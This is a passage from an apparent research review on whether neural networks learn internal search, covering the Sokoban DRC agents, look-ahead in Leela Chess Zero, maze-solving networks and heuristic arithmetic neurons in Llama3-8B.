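To test why the agent prefers short routes, researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the agent chose the longer route, which arrived with a stronger signal. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, the agent chose the shorter. The agent therefore favors short routes because they reach the target sooner, so training didn't have to produce an evaluator that measures length.

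### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues described this agent as an agentic mesa-optimizer in 2025, but they were much more doubtful in 2024. They said then, with low confidence, that the agent did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had found no sign that it held two plans at once and no way to read a plan's value. The thinking time that a level needed also did not match the number of positions that A* had to examine.

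The later work provides much of the missing evidence. It shows that two routes can be active at once, that the network chooses between them based on their strengths, and that removing particular kernels prevents it from choosing. This is search under the definition used for A*, although the candidates are often parts of routes rather than complete plans.

It is less clear whether the agent has the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. Researchers can read the strength of an arrow, but it only indicates whether one push seems to lead somewhere useful. Nobody has identified a score for a whole four-box plan. The network does output an estimate of future reward, which Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate is calculated from the plan, and nobody has shown that it helps choose the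 plan.

Some of Bush and colleagues' results suggest that the agent has an objective of its own. They gave their DRC network levels with the agent removed, so that no move could earn a reward, and it still formed routes from boxes to targets. The network may have learned to connect boxes with targets as a goal, or it may run a fixed routine whenever boxes and targets are present. Either way, it can't take a different goal, so this isn't general-purpose search.

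The account of the mechanism is also incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes its plan. Calling the agent a "mesa-optimizer" seems reasonable if an objective can be spread across many local scores. If the definition requires a single objective against which the network checks whole plans, they haven't shown that the agent has one.

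### What the checkpoints recorded

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves during the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. They trained new probes for each checkpoint and measured how well the probes could read the agent's plan. They also measured how much the plan improved over 15 extra passes, and how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve only with five thinking steps.

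Early in training, the probes could already read plans in the network, and the network could improve those plans with extra passes. The checkpoints with the most readable plans tended to benefit most from thinking time, and this held for all three layers. The checkpoints whose plans improved most during the extra passes also tended to benefit most. This second correlation is more informative because it connects the benefit to what the network does with the extra time. After 50 million moves, the probes still scored somewhat lower than they did on the finished agent, so the plans kept improving slowly.

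These correlations can't show which part of the search formed first, because almost any two abilities that improve early in training will be correlated across checkpoints. The route a probe reads from the network depends on several parts of the search, including extending the route, stopping at walls and choosing between directions, so a rising probe score doesn't show which of them improved. Some of the rise may also only reflect more consistent behaviour, because the probes predict what the agent will do later, and an agent that still acts almost at random is hard to predict however well its network plans.

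Two parts that appeared at the same checkpoint could also have formed one after the other, because the weights are updated many times between checkpoints. Going by the reported batch size, a million moves is about 3,000 updates.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed one part of the mechanism directly. At each checkpoint, they measured the average weight s that connects a direction's channels to themselves and the average weight c that connects them to channels for other directions. They combined these into

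(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

which is +1 when directions strengthen themselves and suppress each other, and −1 when they do the opposite. It stayed near −1 for the first 10 million moves and reached +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. They called this a rapid phase transition.

However, this measure can jump when the weights barely change. If s is −0.001 and c is 0.001, it equals −1. If both weights change sign, it equals +1, even though each has moved by only 0.002. The weights were near zero for the first 10 million moves, and by the end of training they had reached about 0.5 for s and 0.2 in magnitude for c. The result shows fairly well when the signs changed, but it doesn't show that winner-takes-all selection started working suddenly.

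Taufeeque and colleagues also say that the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all kernels emerged in distinct phases, but they report measurements only for the winner-takes-all kernels. Extension may well have come first, since there is little to choose between until routes exist. To confirm this, they would have to measure the extension kernels at the same checkpoints, or remove each set of kernels in turn and see when during training its removal began to hurt the agent's play.

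Much of the agent's improvement came after these early changes. In the 2024 study, most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million moves of training. But the agent solved only 47.9% of medium-difficulty levels after 100 million moves, and 76.6% after 2 billion. Over the same period, the benefit from thinking time on these levels slowly declined. The researchers speculated that the agent was developing better heuristics for when to stop and think. If so, search and heuristics kept improving together after the basic planning structure had formed.

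### Why extending a route by one square might help from the start

No experiment has tracked how the first useful route extension emerges in a DRC during training, so the rest of this argument is inference from the network's design and the mechanism found after training. A simple early heuristic would be to push a box right if there is a target immediately to its right. An extension kernel that copies this planned push one square to the left would let the agent also handle a box two squares from the target. The agent gets a point for each box it places, so this can increase its reward even if it fails the level.

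The design makes that small change unusually valuable. The network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board, so a rule learned in one corner also works in the others. It also reuses the kernel on every pass, so a rule that extends a route by one square can extend it by several without new weights, unlike in a standard transformer.

A weak kernel could also help. Suppose each extension passes on a fraction w of an arrow's strength, and the arrow affects the agent's choice as long as it has at least a tenth of its original strength.

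| Fraction passed on (w) | Squares reached |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 21 |

In this simplified model, strengthening the kernel gradually lengthens the plan. The trained agent shows a similar effect. On boards much larger than those used in training, its planned routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. It could solve a zig-zag level up to 15 squares wide, but after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update its memory by 1.2, it could solve one 25 squares wide. Multiplying them by 1.4 helped in some larger levels but could also trap the plan in a loop.

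The other parts of the search may also have required little extra learning. Once extension kernels exist, they spread a negative value back from a wall, so pruning requires only that negative value. The network could also already select moves crudely before any winner-takes-all kernels formed, because its output favours the action with the strongest support. This would make it less of a problem that each part of a search is useless without the others.

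Comparisons between designs give this some support. The LSTM, whose memory didn't follow the board's layout, learned far more slowly than the DRC. A DRC with nine different layers and one pass per move learned more slowly at first than the version with three layers and three passes, but eventually performed about as well. These networks also differ in other ways, including their number of weights, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of reusing a rule.

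Repeated passes may help without being necessary. Bush and colleagues also trained a ResNet with no memory and 24 blocks of layers, each with its own weights. Their preliminary results suggest that it planned too. Its planned box routes became more accurate over roughly the first ten blocks, and its plan for its own movements kept improving until about the sixteenth. Training apparently produced a similar process even though it had to learn each block's weights separately. But the ResNet still used the same kernels at every square of the board, so this result doesn't show what would happen if weights weren't shared across squares.

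This account also covers only the routes of individual boxes. Sokoban is hard largely because the boxes get in each other's way, and an agent that plans each route well can still push them in the wrong order. The DRC often gets the order right, and Bush and colleagues saw it change its plan when two boxes were heading for the same target. How it coordinates the boxes is still mostly unknown, so that part of its planning could have formed gradually or suddenly.

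## Look-ahead inside chess networks

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, has a much larger network than the Sokoban agents and must handle an opponent's replies. Its developers built it to win games, not to show that networks can plan. The program normally runs a separate search, but its network can also choose moves alone. Researchers have found that when it does, the network uses representations of its own future moves. They know much less about how training produced this ability.

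### Learning from the results of a search

Leela follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Like MuZero, it has a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game. A hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore lines of play, returning more often to moves that have a high probability or lead to good positions.

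Each move's share of these visits becomes the training target for the policy. If 600 of 800 visits go to one move, the target for that move is 75%. Training lowers

−Σ π_m log p_m

where π_m is the share of visits that went to move m and p_m is the network's probability for it. As McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, point out, this indirectly pushes the network to predict the consequences of its moves. The Leela network that researchers have studied most learned from searches run by an earlier model. It has a single pass through 15 layers to approximate their results.

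Even a rough approximation of the search can lower this loss. Suppose the search gives 90% of its visits to a surprising sacrifice, and the network gives that move a probability of 5%. If a crude look-ahead raises this to 10%, the loss falls by about 0.62, even though the network would still play something else. On the star graphs, partial progress lowered the loss only when the arms varied in length. Chess tactics also vary in length, which should help a network build search step by step.

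But the same loss also rewards heuristics that agree with the search. In a Go experiment in *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), networks trained with a search that favoured tactical moves put 21.5% to 24% of their probability on such moves when playing without the search, versus 0.3% for a network trained without that guidance. The networks had learned to propose captures and rescues, but these figures don't show whether they computed why the moves were good. Training encourages look-ahead mainly in positions where the search overturns the network's initial evaluation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* notes that the network learns little from searches that mostly repeat that evaluation.

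### Activity on the squares of future moves

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without its external search. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for information about a move in the lists for the squares it involves. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the network's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's next turn.

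They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move. To remove puzzles that simple heuristics could solve, they dropped any in which a much smaller network gave more than a 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4.

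Jenner and colleagues slightly altered the board in each puzzle, for instance by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that changed Leela's output but barely affected the small network's. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing its activity on one square, in one layer, with activity from the altered board.

Doing this at layer 10 to the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, doing it to the most important other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

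One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seemed to compute the effects of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, they took the heads matching the piece that would make that move and blocked the information those heads carried from its destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other piece types had little effect.

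Given the first move's destination, a probe trained on the network's activations after layer 12 correctly predicted the third move's destination 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached 15%.

These numbers come from an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares several.

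### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the network's third and fourth turns. The fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes could still recover some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy, so that move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

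The mechanism depended heavily on the pattern of squares. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the network had just moved to and the network then moved to a different square. It seemed to respond to this pattern in moves one to three, three to five, or five to seven. This resembles how the Sokoban agents reuse a rule for extending a route, because a connection that helps with short tactics could also help with longer ones. L12H12 was also more important in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in those that didn't.

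To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz used 609 positions where it was almost evenly split between two first moves. Disrupting the first move's square in one line made the network favour the other line, which would happen in any system that chooses between two moves. But disrupting the third move's square in one line often had the same effect, which suggests that later moves in both lines influence the choice.

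A newer Leela network appears to handle competing moves largely in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activity into many simpler features and found the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only about 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network rated one move much higher. Features for the same move also influenced each other much more than they influenced features for the other move. Since the output compares the moves' scores, the network has candidates, scores and a way to select between them. But separate heuristics for each move could produce the same pattern, so these results don't establish that the network looks ahead along each line.

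### Solutions that the last layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, first titled *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek tested what Leela would play if its calculation stopped early. They switched off the contributions of the later layers and read a move from what remained. They then played the resulting versions against each other to give each an Elo rating, where higher means stronger play.

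| Last layer used (numbered from 0) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, input only | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14, full network | 2268 |

In one example, the preferred move changed from a greedy capture in the early layers to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the correct sacrifice. Most of the late improvement comes after L12H12 brings information back from future moves. This fits the look-ahead account, although the later layers also do much else. These changes occur across the layers of a single trained network, so they don't show how its abilities developed during training.

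In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move highest, but the full network played a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The same tests still detected look-ahead in these puzzles: probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and cutting the key connection in L12H12 still reduced the probability of the correct move.

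The last layers seemed to favour safe moves too strongly. When the researchers shifted the activity at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

Positions like these puzzles were probably too rare in training to correct Leela's preference for safety, which usually helps. The training target is a less likely explanation. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that imitating a search is a poor match for playing without one, but when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the target would have favoured the solution.

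Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in a position with checkmate in one move. Their network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Suppressing the feature that detects one of the player's own pawns, a pawn with no part in the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%.

These failures also suggest how look-ahead could start small. In Leela, look-ahead adjusts the scores of moves that other parts of the network also score, so it doesn't decide the move alone. A weak early version could choose between moves that the heuristics scored almost equally and do little harm in other positions. It would also avoid some of the added computation that created a barrier in the earlier calculation, though it would still use some of the network's capacity.

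### Strong play without external search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, would rate each legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion examples. During play, a simple program uses the transformer to rate every legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without exploring the positions that follow. This is still a search over single moves, but the program lists the moves and chooses among them.

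The transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. In a tournament between programs, external search still made a large difference.

| Player | Explores future positions | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
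|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |

The 566-point gap between the two versions of Leela corresponds to a match score of about 96%, so any look-ahead the network does internally is a poor substitute for the full search.

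Results like these show that a network can play at grandmaster level without external search, but they don't prove that heuristics are enough, as people sometimes claim. Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine the transformer's internals, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may look ahead as Leela does, since the two are similar in design and strength. Among smaller transformers with equal numbers of parameters, those with 8 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, compared with 54.7% for those with 2 layers. Performance stopped improving at about 16 layers. The extra layers could have helped by allowing more steps of look-ahead or more complicated heuristics.

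Unfamiliar boards are a better test, because a general search needs only the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to imitate Stockfish's moves, but left some kinds of position out of its training data, such as boards with three white queens. In puzzles of the excluded kinds, the network found Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, almost as often as in ordinary puzzles (70.5%). On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's top ten. Its knowledge of the rules transferred much better than its ability to choose good moves, which counts against a general search, though a network that searched with a badly miscalibrated evaluator might fail in the same way.

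### A partial search or a heuristic about future moves

A heuristic can depend on a future move without comparing plans. For example, a rule might raise the score of a knight sacrifice whenever a pawn would have to capture the knight and a rook could then attack the king. The network's activity on the rook's destination square would affect its choice of first move, and a probe could read that activity. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

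This explanation fits well with both the dependence on particular patterns of squares and the apparent unimportance of the opponent's replies. Cruz found that when a reply landed on a square not shared with the other moves, disrupting that square had no significant direct effect, although probes suggested that the network held some information about the reply. A chess search has to consider replies, because a plan must work against the best one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter.

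If a network searched one move per layer, longer checkmates might need deeper layers. The closest test is in Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players at an adjustable skill level. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that raising the skill level shifted the calculation towards deeper layers, but the shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one. This is weak evidence about Leela, because Litman measured the effect of the skill level, not how deep in the network a checkmate is calculated.

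A list of stored tactics doesn't explain everything, however. The piece-movement heads can follow a piece from a square it hasn't reached yet, the same connection seems to work at several distances, and the consequences of a competing line can change the decision. The network is probably best described as doing a partial search that covers a few kinds of line. In some positions, it predicts what candidate moves lead to and uses those predictions to score them, which is search by the definition used for A*. Nobody has shown that it examines replies systematically or can be given goals other than winning, so it isn't general-purpose search.

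Leela's network therefore resembles a middle stage in the proposed route from reflexes to planning, with short look-ahead that works only in some situations. This makes gradual assembly more plausible, because incomplete planning can still improve play. But removing a connection from a finished network measures only how much it helps when all the other parts are present. The connection might have been useless when training first began to form it.

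### Chess concepts during training

McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero's network across a million training steps. At many checkpoints, they trained probes to read human chess concepts from each of its 20 blocks of layers. Starting at about 32,000 steps, many concepts became easier to read, while the network's choice of openings was also changing quickly. Early in training, the network's value output depended mainly on material (the pieces each side has left). King safety and piece mobility became important only later. A second training run produced very similar results.

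The concept closest to look-ahead was whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. Probes detected this more accurately in later blocks, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network had learned at least a single-move look-ahead. But a heuristic could recognize a mating threat from the arrangement of the pieces, and they didn't alter the network's activity to test whether it used this information. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) studied agents on two small boards and found that probes could detect mating threats in one agent at the very beginning of training. A successful probe for this concept is therefore weak evidence of learned look-ahead.

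Other work has tracked simpler abilities. Mészáros and colleagues found that their network learned first to move only its own pieces. *Playing Dumb* (2026) compares 172 concepts across skill levels, but all of them describe the current board, and the paper notes that they don't measure planning over several moves. None of these studies tracks across checkpoints how future moves influence the present one, which is the sense of look-ahead meant here.

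The parts of the look-ahead mechanism suggest an order in which they could have formed. Attention heads that follow how pieces move would help the network represent attacks and defences on the current board, so training could build them before any look-ahead existed. Jenner and colleagues think these heads probably still do simpler jobs like this. L12H12 would then only need to connect a promising later move to the first move. That connection could have strengthened gradually, or it could have remained useless until the network represented future moves well enough. Repeating the interventions on checkpoints saved during training could show which happened.

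## Planning and goal-seeking inside maze-solving networks

The parts of a search are easier to tell apart in mazes than in chess. The world model is a map of which squares connect, the goal is a place on the map, and the plan is a route. Researchers have found maps and goals inside several maze-solving networks, but much less evidence that these networks compare routes. This may be partly because most of the mazes have only one route to the goal.

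### A network drawn to both cheese and a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters, sees the maze as an image and chooses one move at a time. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

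In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. The model used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were short.

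A good route planner would ignore the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, because the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take the influence of this distance as a sign that seeing nearby cheese activates cheese-seeking. The evidence for this is weak, because leaving the distance out lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, and the distance had no effect in three related networks.

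About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from another maze changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 values to a high number often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

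The researchers could also change the two attractions separately. They measured how adding cheese to a maze changed the network's activity, and subtracting that change made the agent largely ignore the cheese. They measured a similar change for the corner by opening a path further into it, and adding that change drew the agent there. Doing both at once produced both effects.

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. This fits shard theory, whose co-developer Alexander Turner supervised the project. A network that searched only for cheese would reach it wherever it was. However, a search whose evaluator gave credit for both the cheese and the corner could also produce the observed behaviour, and the experiments didn't test for such a search. They showed where the network represents a goal, but not how it finds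 a route to it.

The agent's attractions to the corner and to the cheese could have developed gradually. In training, heading for the corner always brought the agent close to the cheese, and approaching nearby cheese would have taken it the rest of the way. Either attraction would have increased the reward even while the other was still weak.

### Maps inside transformers

Researchers have looked more directly for maps in transformers that read mazes as text. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), the network gets a list of connected squares in random order, a start and a target, and must write out the path. The best network had 12 layers and produced exactly the right path in 82.4% of new 6 × 6 mazes with forks. Its path ended at the target in 99.2% of them, but sometimes went through walls.

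Ivanitskiy and colleagues used linear probes to decode almost the whole maze from a network's activity at just the token before the path begins. The probes worked best at the second layer, which left ten more layers that could use this information. Their accuracy is slightly inflated because the outer walls are the same in every maze. In a smaller network, the researchers also found an attention head that focused on squares one step from the current position, which would help the network avoid walls. They didn't identify a circuit that searches for the route.

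In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a map influences the path in two six-layer transformers. The models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, first-layer attention heads gathered information about the two ends of each connection at the semicolon that followed it in the text. This resembles the first step in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer.

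The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that represented connections. This second network describes the maze-solving network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan used two, one for the particular connection and one shared by all connections. Switching on a feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze could make the network take a path through that connection.

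Adding maze connections inside the network worked better than removing them. With Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases, although the network failed when the researchers wrote the extra connections into the text. Spies and colleagues attribute that failure to Stan's position encoding, which doesn't extend to longer inputs. Stan's route-finding could therefore handle more connections than its position encoding could.

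These edits show that the later layers use the map to choose a path, but not how they choose it. Adding a connection can create a second, shorter route, and a network that takes it might have compared the two. But a network that traces connections back from the target could also take the shorter route, because tracing along that route reaches the start first.

### Filling in dead ends

Other maze-solving networks apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can run for longer on larger mazes. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced a version of the task for such networks, in which the network receives a picture of a maze and has to mark every square on the correct path. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two networks that other researchers had trained only on 9 × 9 mazes.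 One, DT-Net, solved every test maze up to 99 × 99 when it ran for 3,000 iterations.

DT-Net seems to solve mazes by dead-end filling, a much simpler method than general planning. The method blocks off any square with only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the target, and repeats this until only the path remains. On 143,000 mazes, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including many wrong answers. In mazes with loops, for example, both left the loops in the answer, because a loop has no dead end to fill.

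Dead-end filling is easy to build gradually because each round makes the picture more accurate, so a network that can do only one round already has a lower error than one that can do none. In a maze with three straight wrong branches that are one, three and six squares long, one round of filling reduces the ten wrong squares to seven, three rounds leave three, and six rounds leave none. DT-Net's training also rewarded this kind of progress by running the network for a random number of rounds, then training it to reach the solution from there in another random number of rounds.

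DT-Net meets the broad definition of general-purpose search within mazes of this kind, because it takes any start and target and returns a route. Although it does better when run for more iterations, it never scores one route against another, so it doesn't meet the definition of search used for A*.

DT-Net doesn't fully match even dead-end filling. In its training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have solved them.

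The researchers also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Opening each wall with a probability of 1% greatly improved overall accuracy, but as they added more loops, the networks got worse at larger mazes. They couldn't match the new networks' behaviour to any known algorithm. More varied training made the networks more capable overall without clearly giving them a more general method, which is a problem for the argument that diverse tasks favour search.

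### A planning circuit predicted in advance

The clearest evidence of planning in this group comes from a neuroscience paper, *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026). Jensen and colleagues designed a circuit by hand as a theory of how the brain plans, then checked whether gradient descent would produce something similar. They call the circuit a spacetime attractor because its activity settles into a pattern that represents a path through space and time.

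The circuit has a separate group of neurons for each future step. One neuron might stand for "at square 5 in three moves". If r_d(i) is the activity of the neuron for being at square i in d moves, the settled pattern satisfies

r_d(i) ∝ exp(βR_d(i)) · Σ_j A_ij r_{d−1}(j) · Σ_k A_ki r_{d+1}(k)

Here R_d(i) is the reward at that place and time, β sets how much rewards matter, and A_ij is 1 if the agent can move from square j to square i and 0 otherwise. A square becomes active if it will be rewarding at the right moment, the agent can reach it from an active square one step earlier, and it leads to an active square one step later. The connections A are the world model, and the rewards come from outside the circuit.

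Several paths can be active at first, but they compete until one remains. Jensen and colleagues contrast this process with search, which they define as simulating paths one after another. The process is a search under the definition used for A*, and it considers candidate paths in parallel. It resembles the process in the Sokoban agents, whose path channels separate near moves from later ones and whose competing routes suppress each other.

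The circuit was compared with two standard learning methods on small mazes. Temporal-difference learning stores a long-term value for each square. The successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each square, and combines this with the current rewards.

| Task | Temporal-difference learning | Successor representation | Spacetime attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal always in the same place | Solves | Solves | Solves |
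| Goal changes between trials | Fails | Solves | Solves |
| Goal moves during a trial | Fails | Fails | Solves |
| Every square's reward changes at each step | Fails | Fails | Solves |

The researchers then trained ordinary recurrent networks with 800 units to choose the best next move, without explicitly training them to represent later moves. On the task where every reward changes, decoders could read the networks' future positions before the networks moved. The connections between the groups of activity for consecutive steps closely matched the maze (a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for other mazes).

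In one test, two paths were almost equally good. A strong push towards one square on the slightly worse path made the network switch its whole plan to that path, including steps the researchers hadn't pushed directly. When the push ended, the hand-built circuit kept the new plan, but the trained network returned to the better one.

In the reviews published with the first version of the paper, one reviewer suggested that the reward inputs might already contain most of the plan. That seems too strong for the last task, because the network has to combine the rewards with the walls and sometimes give up an immediate reward for a larger one later. But the inputs supply the reward at every square at every moment, so the network doesn't have to learn to evaluate individual outcomes. Another reviewer pointed out that the plans were very short. The trained networks planned at most six moves on a 4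 × 4 grid.

### What makes a network compare routes

Jensen and colleagues also trained networks of the same design on the tasks with a single goal. These networks didn't reliably develop a representation of each future step, and they failed when tested on the task where every reward changes. Training penalized large weights and high activity, and these networks had less of both, so they seem to have found solutions that were good enough and incurred a smaller penalty. Because the design stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that the task determines whether a network learns to plan.

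It also suggests why the other maze networks show so little sign of comparing routes. If a maze has no loops, a network can find the only route by eliminating dead ends or tracing back from the target, and an evaluator that ranks routes wouldn't reduce its error. Training would favor such an evaluator only if the training mazes regularly had several routes of different quality.

Design matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate. Repeated layers help DT-Net and the Sokoban agents, but the maze transformers work without them. Knutson and colleagues trained two kinds of repeating network on mazes with loops. The two did about equally well, and the variety of the training mazes seemed to matter more than the design. Size can also limit performance. In experiments by Jensen and colleagues, networks needed about 300 units to represent the future steps, and smaller ones did worse on the hardest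 task.

### Whether the map comes first

The maze transformers have a world model, but no one has found search in them. This might suggest that the world model forms before search, though it could also have formed at the same time as the layers that use it.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues checked this by training probes on checkpoints of two networks. In the 12-layer network, the map improved most when performance rose most sharply. They call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map helps the network solve mazes. The result gives no sign that a good map existed long before the network could use it.

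This result is more informative because the network received gradients only from its path predictions, so training never rewarded it for predicting the description of the maze. The map could develop only by improving those path predictions. It could improve them before the network could plan, because even a network that picks a branch at random at each fork makes fewer mistakes if it represents where the walls are.

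The second network never developed a clear map that linear probes could read. It trained only on mazes without forks, where only the first step requires a choice and every later step follows the corridor. It chose the first step correctly in 71.5% of these mazes and a typical later step correctly in 97.3%. This is much like the networks that learned to follow the arms of star graphs without learning which arm to choose. Other transformers also solved many mazes without a readable map, although the very best transformers had one.

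The recurrent networks of Jensen and colleagues provide some evidence that a partial map is useful. With some training settings, networks got stuck with an incomplete map of the maze, never learning that certain neighbouring squares were connected. They planned less well than networks with complete maps, and performance generally improved with the accuracy of the map. A planner of this kind can therefore improve one connection at a time, though training doesn't always complete the map.

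## Networks that solve arithmetic and board tasks with many small rules

A network can easily build a bag of heuristics gradually because each rule can help without the others. Researchers have found what look like bags of heuristics in language models that do arithmetic and in a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Others have found compact algorithms for addition, in some cases in the same language models. The question for gradual assembly is whether, as training continues, the rules turn into one algorithm, are replaced by an algorithm that develops beside them, or persist.

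### The neurons that do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models that had learned arithmetic only from ordinary training text. They focused on Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those the model answered correctly.

To find the parts involved, the researchers replaced one component's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance with everything else fixed at its average activity.

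They then tested individual neurons, the units that make up a feed-forward layer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the problem, and many directly raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. One is active in subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to whether a number is even, to its remainder after division, or to its exact value. Some respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem and pass information to later layers.

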